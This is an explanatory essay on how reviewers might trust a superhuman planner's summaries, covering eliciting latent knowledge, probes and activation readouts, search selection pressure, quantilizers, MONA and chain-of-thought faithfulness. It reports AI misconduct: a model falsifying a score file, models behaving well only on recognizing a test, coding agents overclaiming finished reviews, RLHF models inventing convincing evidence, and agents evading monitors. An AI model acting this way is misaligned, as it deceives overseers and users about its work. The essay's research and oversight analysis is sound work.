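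The human simulator gives the answers people would give because its training rewarded it for doing so. This requires no intent to deceive. In the irrigation case, it would say that the drinking water is safe whenever a reviewer who read the plan would think so, which makes its answer useless to that reviewer.

### Penalizing information that comes late

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing both sides of a game. One side proposes a training method, and the other describes a situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. Since the two reporters make the same number of errors in training, many of the proposals add a penalty that only the human simulator should find expensive:

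*total cost = errors on training questions + penalty*

One proposal uses the order in which the predictor works things out. Suppose it simulates a robbery hour by hour. In hour 3, the thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. In hour 9, the screen rips and people see the empty pedestal. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the simulation reaches hour 3. The human simulator has to wait until hour 9, because until then it can't tell whether people will find out. A penalty of one point per simulated hour therefore favors the direct translator, which loses 3 points while the human simulator loses 9.

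In the counterexample, a thief plans to steal the diamond in hour 3. In hour 1, he tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, in a way nobody could notice. After hour 1, it is unclear whether he will succeed, but already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could therefore stop as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, and answer "yes" after hour 1 with a penalty of only one point. Training could teach this shortcut if it ever saved time on the training questions, where the diamond really is safe whenever people think it is.

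### 197 proposals

In January 2022, *Prizes for ELK proposals* from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that survived every known counterexample. The contest drew 197 proposals, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. A proposal could win even if a new counterexample defeated it, and the results describe counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

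One winner suggested penalizing reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has hardly changed. In a series of ten thefts, for example, the thief might put up a screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone every time, while the human simulator does so for the first nine attempts and then answers "safe" on the tenth. But the penalty requires defining a small change in terms of the predictor's internal state. That state might be more like a list of sentences, in which the small change of adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

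Another popular idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could cheat by hiding information for the second AI in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. ARC acknowledges that such situations may never come up in practice. It concentrates on worst cases because a method that works on today's systems might stop working, with little warning, soon after they surpass people. That is a good reason for researchers to keep looking for a better method. A government deciding whether to trust a particular planner also needs a rough idea of how likely failure is, which a contest of this kind can't provide.

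### Reading the wrong belief

A reporter could avoid simulating its questioner and still read the wrong part of the model. A planner that deals with people has to represent what they believe as well as what is true. For example, to forecast whether the neighbouring district will object, the irrigation planner may represent what that district's water board expects to happen. If the board was right about every scheme in the training data, a reporter that read the board's expectations would get a perfect score in training, but would answer wrongly about the first scheme the board misjudged.

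Some of the planner's knowledge may also be only implicit, so the reporter has to infer it, as a reader infers that a week has passed between two chapters. But a reporter that could read only a few of the planner's variables might guess the rest from what usually happens in irrigation schemes. When nobody understands a model's internal representations, it is hard to tell good inference from this kind of guessing.

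### When the concepts don't match

ARC bases all its counterexamples on an ontology mismatch, in which the predictor and people describe the world with different concepts. People think of a diamond as a solid object, but a predictor might track only atoms. It might also forecast a society using laws about how ideas spread, without ever representing what individual people want. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier case, in which the model's internal variables don't correspond to anything a person would call a concept.

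Unlike the foreign official, who had to learn the concept of *jeong*, the reviewer here already understands what it means for taps to run dry. The planner may be the one that lacks the concept. Suppose it tracks the water pressure in ten million small blocks of rock and uses the results to forecast harvests. Someone could work out from those numbers whether the neighbours' taps will run dry, but only if they knew which blocks lie under the district and how far the pressure can fall before the wells fail.

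A dishonest planner represents the dry taps in a form it could report, but reports something else. Removing its reason to deceive would solve that problem. An ontology mismatch can produce the same false answer even when the planner has no reason to deceive, because training did not produce the right translation from its concepts into human ones.

The mismatch also affects which reporter training is likely to produce. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, whose size doesn't depend on the planner. A direct translator needs rules for converting the planner's variables into human concepts, and these can become longer as the planner grows. In an invented example, the model of the reviewer takes a million numbers, while the translation rules take 100,000 for a small planner and 50 million for a large one. A penalty on complexity would then favour the direct translator for the small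 planner and the human simulator for the large one. Researchers who tested the penalty only on the small planner would conclude that it worked.

Nobody yet knows how severe the mismatches will be. If John Wentworth is right that very different minds settle on similar concepts, severe ones should be rare. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether this problem made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

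### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether they could recover the truth from models that had learned to give wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained 96 of these models on twelve kinds of true-or-false question. The models learned to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake if the name was "Bob". On addition questions, for example, a model given the name "Bob" learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so it would call 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

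The researchers then trained probes, which are simple formulas that take a weighted sum of a model's activations and produce a score for how likely a statement is to be true. They trained the probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. To measure success, they used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared each probe with a floor, set by a probe that had learned Bob's answers, and a ceiling, set by one that had learned the right answers from Alice's prompts:

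*share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap. It recovered 75% in a harder test, where it was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The average AUROC floor in that test was 0.53 and the average ceiling was 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.79. The models' activations clearly still encoded much of the truth when their answers were wrong, but a reviewer who relied on the probe would still make many mistakes.

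Methods that need no correct answers for training would be the most useful for superhuman plans, since nobody would have to supply the answers. The two methods of this kind did much worse when trained on a mixture of all the examples, recovering 15% and 36% of the gap. Both still needed some correct answers to determine which end of their scale meant "true".

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned the probes' normal scores on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. A reviewer can use a detector like this to identify answers they shouldn't trust, though not to find the right ones.

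A real planner might be harder to read than these models, each of which had learned the right answers from Alice's prompts and a single systematic error from Bob's. The experiment also can't fully separate the two kinds of reporter. A probe that found "what a knowledgeable person would say" would score as well as one that found the truth, because the two agree on every question in the test.

### Descriptions in ordinary sentences

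A probe tests for one thing chosen in advance. Newer methods try to describe a model's internal state in words. Some train a separate decoder to interpret the activations, while *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to do the reporting.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, use two models. As *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, the first model receives a list of activations, *z*, and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the list, producing *ẑ*. The reward depends on how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

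*reward = −2 × (1 − cos(z, ẑ))*

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, an unrelated one −2 and an exactly opposite one −4. The method doesn't require anyone to supply a correct description, so it could in principle work on states that people don't understand.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether these descriptions reveal things that a model can't or won't state when asked. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The researchers phrased questions about attributes like this one in 32 ways, and gave the model either the text or descriptions of its activations at four to eight random places in the text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing. It had apparently picked up clues while reading that it didn't use when asked directly, although the extra training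 of the description-writing model may also have contributed to the higher accuracy.

The reward is essentially the idea from the ARC contest of rewarding a reporter when a second AI can reconstruct the predictor's state from its answers. However, a description that contained a private code, or a false statement that happened to help the second model, could be rewarded as much as a true one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that both models are first trained on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that came before each set of activations. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it may also encourage the first model to write what a good reader would say about the text, whether or not the model under study represents it.

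### What a model can put into words

Anthropic's researchers have studied which internal representations a model can report at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's internal state disposes it to say, now or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

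*word scores = W × J × h*

where *h* is the state at some layer of the network. *J* is the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final layer, measured over a thousand prompts, and *W* converts the final layer into a score for each word.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

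They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder equally strongly. The model's reports therefore depend mostly on a small part of what it represents.

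The remainder still affects what the model does. The researchers had the model continue passages whose lines were roughly equal in length. It started new lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model correctly answered 46 for one passage. They then replaced the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The model's answer changed to 65, but the same replacement did not change where it broke lines.

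The same thing happened with a passage in Spanish. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said the passage was in French. When asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

A planner could similarly give one account of how much water its scheme uses while different information controls the pumps, without trying to mislead anyone. The line-length test is somewhat encouraging for reviewers because the model could report the number when asked, though a reviewer must first think of the question.

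The lens can also reveal assessments that a model does not state. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the file that held the score, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values. In another case, Sonnet 4.5 read staged emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It did not attempt blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Someone deciding whether to release the model would want to know that its good behaviour depended partly on recognizing a test.

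These results come from the company that makes the models, though it has released code so that others can try the lens on open ones. The lens has one entry per token, so "prompt injection" (text planted to manipulate a model) appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, so a list containing "district", "water" and "empty" wouldn't show which district will run out. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to read out longer phrases, but a concept that has no name might still not appear clearly. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that every sophisticated plan would show up in the lens, partly because a harmful behaviour that a model had practised enough might run automatically, as its line breaks do.

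### Facts that nobody can check

In all these experiments, people could find the right answer another way, by doing the sum, looking up the essay writer's native language, counting the characters in a line or reading the falsified file. These results show that models often represent facts they don't state, and that people can recover some of them.

When nobody can check a fact, a reviewer has to assume that the method still works. This assumption may be wrong, because the human simulator correctly answers every question people can check and fails on the others. Mallen and colleagues explain that nobody can run their experiment on questions experts can't answer, because there would be no correct answers to compare the results with.

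Researchers can partly test a reporter by having non-experts train it and experts grade it. If its answers match the experts' on questions that fool the non-experts, it isn't merely simulating the non-experts, but it might be simulating the experts. The Alignment Research Center considered training a reporter on the verdicts of a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead learn to predict a judge slightly better than the best one in the series, and a clever enough plan could still fool that judge.

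An imperfect readout of a planner's internal state is still useful if it makes different mistakes from the reviewer's other sources. Suppose the planner's summaries omit 10% of serious harms and the readout misses 20%. If the errors are independent, together they miss only 2%. But if the readout has learned to predict what a person who read the summary would believe, it will miss every harm the summary omits, and together they will still miss 10%.

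## What happens when plans are selected for how they look in summary?

Suppose 10% of irrigation schemes would do serious harm, and a planner's summaries omit the harm in a tenth of those cases. A reviewer who read summaries of randomly chosen schemes would be misled about only one in a hundred. But suppose the planner draws up 1,000 schemes and submits the one with the best summary. About ten of the 1,000 will have a hidden harm, and those ten may well look best, because taking the next district's water raises harvests and the summaries omit the harm to that district. If so, the one summary the reviewer reads will be misleading.

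When plans are selected for how they look in summary, the search or training process favours whatever scores well with the reviewer, including plans that score well because the reviewer misjudges them. This selection pressure doesn't require a dishonest planner. It also changes which plans reviewers see, so a failure rate measured on one population of plans may not hold for the plans a search selects.

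### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong, who had called summarizing nearly the whole problem of tool AI, later described an extreme version of this. He imagines a malicious superintelligence confined to designing future worlds for people to inspect. If the inspectors approve a world, it comes about exactly as designed, so the AI can do harm only through its choice of worlds. The inspectors can apply their values, ask follow-up questions and use any summary measures they like. But a whole future is far more complicated than these checks, so the AI can design a world that passes all of them and put terrible suffering where nobody will look. Armstrong calls this a siren world. Such a world might even seem strange and wrong at first, but careful inspectors could come to approve of it because the longer they studied it, the more they seemed to learn about their own values.

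Armstrong then removes the malicious AI from the scenario. If siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search for the world that inspectors would like best could find one without anybody having designed it. He considers the reply that being happy is easier than faking happiness, so good worlds should outnumber siren worlds. Even if that is true, the search still favours worlds that impress inspectors. He calls the most impressive ones marketing worlds, which needn't contain any hidden evil but may still be terrible places to live.

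In one of his comparisons, one superintelligence looks after people who are happy and free to do as they like, while another controls puppets that can act out any feeling. An outside observer who scores both worlds for happiness will probably score the puppets higher, because happy people don't spend all their time showing that they are happy. Adding more stages of inspection would only lead the search to worlds that pass every stage, as with extra cameras in the diamond vault.

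No real planner could search every possible future, and Armstrong doesn't estimate how far a smaller search could go before it ran into trouble.

### A report that makes itself true

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky contains a smaller example, which he adapted from a commenter. Suppose people get tired of taking a machine's plans on faith and require them to be understandable. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that nothing will help, that death is near and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the patient understood everything the machine said.

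Here the report was part of the plan. The machine chose it partly for its effect on the reader, which produced the result the machine was looking for. Yudkowsky thinks other criteria would fail differently. If the machine were scored only on the outcome, it might tell people something false that led them to bring that outcome about. If it were scored on people's happiness, it would have a reason to persuade them to take drugs. He doesn't claim that any particular failure is certain.

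### How much the winner is overrated

A simple model shows how the problem grows with the size of the search. Let *V* be a plan's true value to the reviewer and *X* the error in its summary, so that the plan appears to be worth

*U = V + X*

Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The summaries are then right on average, and a test on randomly chosen plans would find no tendency to flatter. Now let the planner submit the plan with the highest *U*. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score:

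| Plans searched | Winner's apparent value | Winner's true value | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In this model, the winner of a larger search is more overrated, but it is also a better plan. A reviewer who knew about the error could halve every score and still approve the winner. Selection therefore makes the reviewer overestimate the plan without making the choice worse.

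That changes if some plans are harder to summarize than others. Suppose the planner considers 1,000 plain plans, whose summary errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1,000 complicated ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. The true values are equally spread in both groups. The best-looking plain plan will appear to be worth about 3.6 but be worth about 2.9. The best-looking complicated plan will appear to be worth about 7.2 but be worth about 1.4. The planner will almost always submit the complicated plan, though it is worth about half as much. Selecting plans by their summaries therefore favours the plans with the least accurate summaries, even if nobody is trying to make plans hard to understand.

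### When the errors can be enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but much more common under a heavy-tailed one. Suppose the chance that a summary overrates a plan by more than *x* is 1/*x*³ for large *x*. About one plan in 1,000 is then overrated by more than 10, while the chance that a plan's true value exceeds 10 is still less than one in 10²³. A score far above 10 is therefore almost certainly due to error and is almost no evidence of the plan's value. In a search of a million plans, the winner might appear to be worth about 100 but be no better than a plan picked at random.

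Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. If value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

*E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞*

As people demand higher and higher scores, the average true value of the plans that qualify falls back to that of an ordinary plan. If the errors are independent and have very light tails, and there is no limit to how good a plan can be, the average true value instead rises without limit.

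The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers often try to limit this problem in training by penalizing a model for moving far from its original behaviour. But Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, a model could earn a huge average score while hardly changing. For example, an answer overrated by a million points would add 100 points to the model's average if it appeared once in 10,000 times.

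They also looked for heavy tails in reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. One open model's scores for 16,000 pieces of text generated by a language model roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The generated texts were also chatbot answers rather than plans.

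A cap on scores would limit the damage, since a plan overrated by 100 would then rank no higher than one that deserved the maximum score. But Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result requires errors to be independent of true value, and they think that probably isn't the case in practice. Armstrong's puppets illustrate why, since effort spent on looking happy can't also be spent on being happy. If plans look better by giving up substance, a larger search could make the winner worse than average even without heavy tails.

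### Flaws that nobody can find in time

A reviewer who studies the winning plan in full may still not discover that it is overrated. Full disclosure may also be inadequate in finance. Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million unless the borrower defaults, and sells a claim to the first $80 million. If each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, the buyer loses money only when more than 20 default. The chance of that is less than 1 in 1,000, so the buyer doesn't need to know which mortgages are bad.

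*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) models a bank that sells many such products and secretly knows which kinds of mortgage are worthless. The bank can put just enough of these into a few products to make them likely to fail. Buyers can see exactly which mortgages went into which product. With unlimited computing power, they could check whether any group of mortgage types turned up too often in some group of products. But there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 types out of 100, and computer scientists conjecture that no efficient shortcut exists. Cryptographers have proposed a code that relies on a problem of this kind being hard. In some versions of the model, buyers who have lost their money still can't prove that the bank rigged the products, and an honest bank has no simple way to prove that it didn't.

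A plan could hide a flaw in the same way. Suppose it assigns 2,000 wells to 200 villages, ten to each, and the planner has worked out which 200 wells will turn salty. Each village can cope with losing up to half its wells. If the planner assigned the wells at random, the chance that at least one village would lose more than half is only about 3%. But the planner could instead give six bad wells to each of 33 villages. The published list of wells would be complete and accurate in both cases.

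The bank rigs its products because it profits from the buyers' losses. A planner may have no such motive, but its search could still pick the harmful arrangement if that arrangement happened to need less pipe and the summary reported only the cost.

Restricting the form of the plan can prevent this. Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proved that if sellers have to build their products in a certain form, where they place the bad assets hardly affects what the products are worth. The villages could similarly assign wells by public lottery, but they would need more pipe because the planner could no longer match each village with the nearest well.

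### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Training can exert the same pressure as a search. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that people, or a program that imitates them, rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing. The models either answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, or wrote short programs. People with relevant experience had three minutes to judge whether a story answer was right and ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

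After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. The evaluators also approved many more of the wrong answers:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | General ratings of chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | Ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
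| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more believable evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were more tangled, so evaluators tended to test them instead of reading them, and the programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the untrained model's, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

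Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training software had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information needed to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The program that scored the arguments wasn't given the stories at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they used a newer model and gave both it and the scoring program the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three setups this way and didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators. They don't dispute the general risk, and write that optimizing for users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

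The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said they had withheld the story from the scoring program on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either. They also said that training software commonly cuts texts short.

The critics seem right that the 2024 figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary training makes a model misleading. But a judge who sees the argument and not the story is in much the same position as a reviewer who sees the summary and not the plan. The cut stories are a poorer match for plan review, because a superhuman planner would know what its plan does and could earn approval by proposing good plans. Neither experiment paired a model that had read everything with a judge who had read only what the model wrote, which is the combination that matters most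 here.

### Searching less

Armstrong's main advice is to search less. A random sample of a thousand worlds is very unlikely to contain a siren or marketing world, but he thinks it is also unlikely to contain a good one. He therefore suggests building the candidate worlds from decisions that people already consider important. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices allow about 33 million futures, and he thinks that is few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them, as long as none of the choices involves switching on an AI that itself tries to impress the inspectors. Another option is to accept any world that seems good enough instead of looking for the one that seems best.

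Searching fewer plans can mean settling for a worse one. In the first normal model, cutting the search from a million plans to 1,000 lowers the winner's true value from 3.4 to 2.3. If one irrigation scheme in a hundred has a hidden harm, a sample of ten still has about a 10% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 1,000 almost certainly includes several. The limit also has to apply to the planner's own thinking. A government that asks for only ten plans gains little if the planner privately searched through a million to find each one.

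A quantilizer is a more exact way to limit a search. Jessica Taylor of MIRI, as the Singularity Institute later became known, proposed it as an alternative to systems that maximize a score, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). One worry behind it was that a system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash because nobody had told it to avoid one. A quantilizer starts with a source of ordinary plans, such as those that human experts would propose. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, so no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before:

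*chance of disaster ≤ (1/q) × chance of disaster among ordinary plans*

If one expert plan in 100,000 would cause a disaster, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will choose a disastrous plan at most once in 1,000 picks, even if every disastrous plan has a perfect summary. In the first normal model, the plan it picks has an average true value of 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the winner among a million plans.

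The guarantee is only as good as the source of plans. A quantilizer that draws on experts' plans won't find a cure the experts would never have thought of. Risks also multiply when a quantilizer chooses each step of a long plan separately. With ten steps, each from the top 10%, the whole sequence could be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as among the experts' plans, so the guarantee would offer no protection. How to train a model to behave this way is an open problem, according to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter.

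### Approving each step by its foreseen effects

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed another restriction, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose each action for the total reward it will lead to:

*maximize rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rₙ*

An agent can therefore learn to do something early on that makes later scores easier to earn, whether or not anyone understands the trick. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the later rewards and replace them with a judgment made at the time:

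*maximize rᵢ + approvalᵢ*

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. In the irrigation case, a planner would get credit for drilling a test well if hydrologists could see why the well would help, but no extra credit if the harvest reports looked good five years later. So the planner would gain nothing from early steps that improved those reports in ways nobody foresaw.

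In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which was scored on those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, which used the same rewards, it scored lower in training but better on good tests that the researchers had set aside. The task had only two steps, and to leave the model room to improve, the researchers had told it that it was a bad programmer. The result is therefore better evidence of how MONA works than of how well it would work on large plans.

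The approval has to come from a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after another copy of the model finished the task, the agent again learned to exploit the scoring. Prediction markets could bring back the same problem, because traders might notice a trick and correctly predict a high score without disclosing it.

MONA rules out some good plans along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, since expert observers didn't see its value. They still expect MONA to allow superhuman performance, because people can recognize useful steps they wouldn't have thought of. One compromise is to take into account outcomes a few steps ahead during training. In a simple grid game, looking further ahead tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to exploit the scoring.

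For summaries, the more serious limit is that MONA doesn't stop an agent from doing well with a single misleading action. An agent can persuade an approver that a step is a good idea in just one action, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain its steps can make this more likely. If a planner submits a complete plan with one summary, the whole review is a single step, and MONA does nothing to make that summary honest. Dividing the plan into smaller steps helps only if the approvers can judge each one and none could do unacceptable harm by itself.

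### Keeping reactions out of training

A stricter rule would forbid training a planner on how reviewers react to its summaries. Training would then not reward the planner for learning which sentences get plans approved. A frightening report would not have raised the score of the machine that drove its patient to despair if that score had not depended on what the patient did next.

Following the rule means losing some useful information, because reactions also show which summaries confuse people. Developers could instead reward a summary when readers correctly answer questions about a plan whose effects are already known. Wen and colleagues' results with models trained on actual correctness suggest that this would mislead people less, but it works only for plans that somebody can check. The rule also has to cover reviewers' tools. Farquhar and colleagues found in their other two experiments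 that ordinary training could teach agents to get around a monitor, and they compare training against a weak monitor to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

If people choose among a planner's plans, or among versions of the planner, by how much they like the summaries, they select for appealing summaries even if the planner never trains on approval. Reviewers can measure the effect with a check that isn't used in the search. Suppose a second assessment is as accurate as the summary but makes independent errors. In the first normal model, the winner among a million plans appears to be worth 6.9. If reviewers apply the second assessment only to that winner, it will give 3.4 on average, which is the plan's true value.

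They could also let the planner use both assessments from the start and submit the plan with the best average. The chosen plan's true value would then rise to about 4.0, but it would appear to be worth 6.0, and the reviewers would have no unused assessment left for detecting the overestimate. The same problem develops more slowly if they reject each plan that fails the second assessment and ask for another until one passes.

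## Should the planner or someone else write the summary?

The planner has the forecasts behind the plan and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives, but its training may have rewarded it for getting plans approved. An independent summarizer has less stake in whether the plan is approved, but it sees only what the planner recorded and may be less capable than the planner.

Suppose the irrigation planner simulated the aquifer 10,000 times and saved only the average harvest. An independent summarizer could describe every well and canal in the plan correctly and still miss that the neighbouring district ran out of water in most of the simulations. It would have to build its own model of the aquifer to find that out. If the planner had saved all the simulations, the summarizer could report the shortage even if the planner's own summary left it out.

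### How accurately agents report their work

AI agents that write software usually finish a job with a report, which people can compare with the log of what the agent did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between programmers and agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

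They also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. For example, a user asked an agent to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The agent's claim about the effect of its edits was false, even though a list of those edits would have been accurate.

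Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran a simpler test of whether agents had opened the files they were supposed to review. They gave twelve models up to five jobs each, such as checking a billing service for security faults. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It claimed to have reviewed everything in 53% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%.

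These false claims often concealed real problems. The researchers planted defects in the files, and agents that opened every file missed 32% of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Those that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their readers at least knew the review was unfinished.

Using more agents didn't make the reports more honest. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate much of the work to other agents, more runs covered every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report didn't mention the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false reports, so these rates are probably higher than for agents' work in general.

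### Training models to admit failure

OpenAI has tried to correct this in training. According to Smyth and colleagues, it gave models impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after OpenAI introduced this method, still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs.

Nobody tested the same models without the training, so it may still have had some effect. But that effect may not have carried over from impossible tasks to tedious ones. A model that learns to report a missing file may not have learned to report skipping a file it could have read. Smyth and colleagues suspect that other parts of training still reward the appearance of finished work, which is easier to produce than the work itself when a task is long.

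Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has finished a task. But it is also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false, if it judges them fairly harmless. A reviewer would therefore want to see the planner's instructions, in case a construction company had asked it to play down the costs.

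A good result on one test may not carry over to another. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the earlier Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of 100 runs. Both results could be right, since the tests measured different things. OpenAI similarly cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

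### Reading the planner's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers could read this "chain of thought" as well as the final report. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, a 2025 paper, calls such reasoning faithful if the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior.

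In one test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches its answer to C without mentioning the remark in its reasoning, the reasoning omits what changed the answer. In another, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake into it to see whether the answer changes. They can also ask contradictory questions, such as whether the north well is deeper than the south well and whether the south well is deeper than the north. A model that argues plausibly for "yes" both times can't be basing both answers on the wells' depths.

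*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary test questions without planted hints and found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that also found reasoning models more faithful, though that comparison tested only hints about what the user believed. Smyth and colleagues cite *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, among their evidence that written reasoning can omit what drove an answer.

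*Lie to Me* also separates faithfulness from monitorability, because reasoning can appear faithful but leave out a key factor. The irrigation planner might truthfully write that it chose certain well sites because drilling there was cheap, without mentioning whose aquifer lay underneath.

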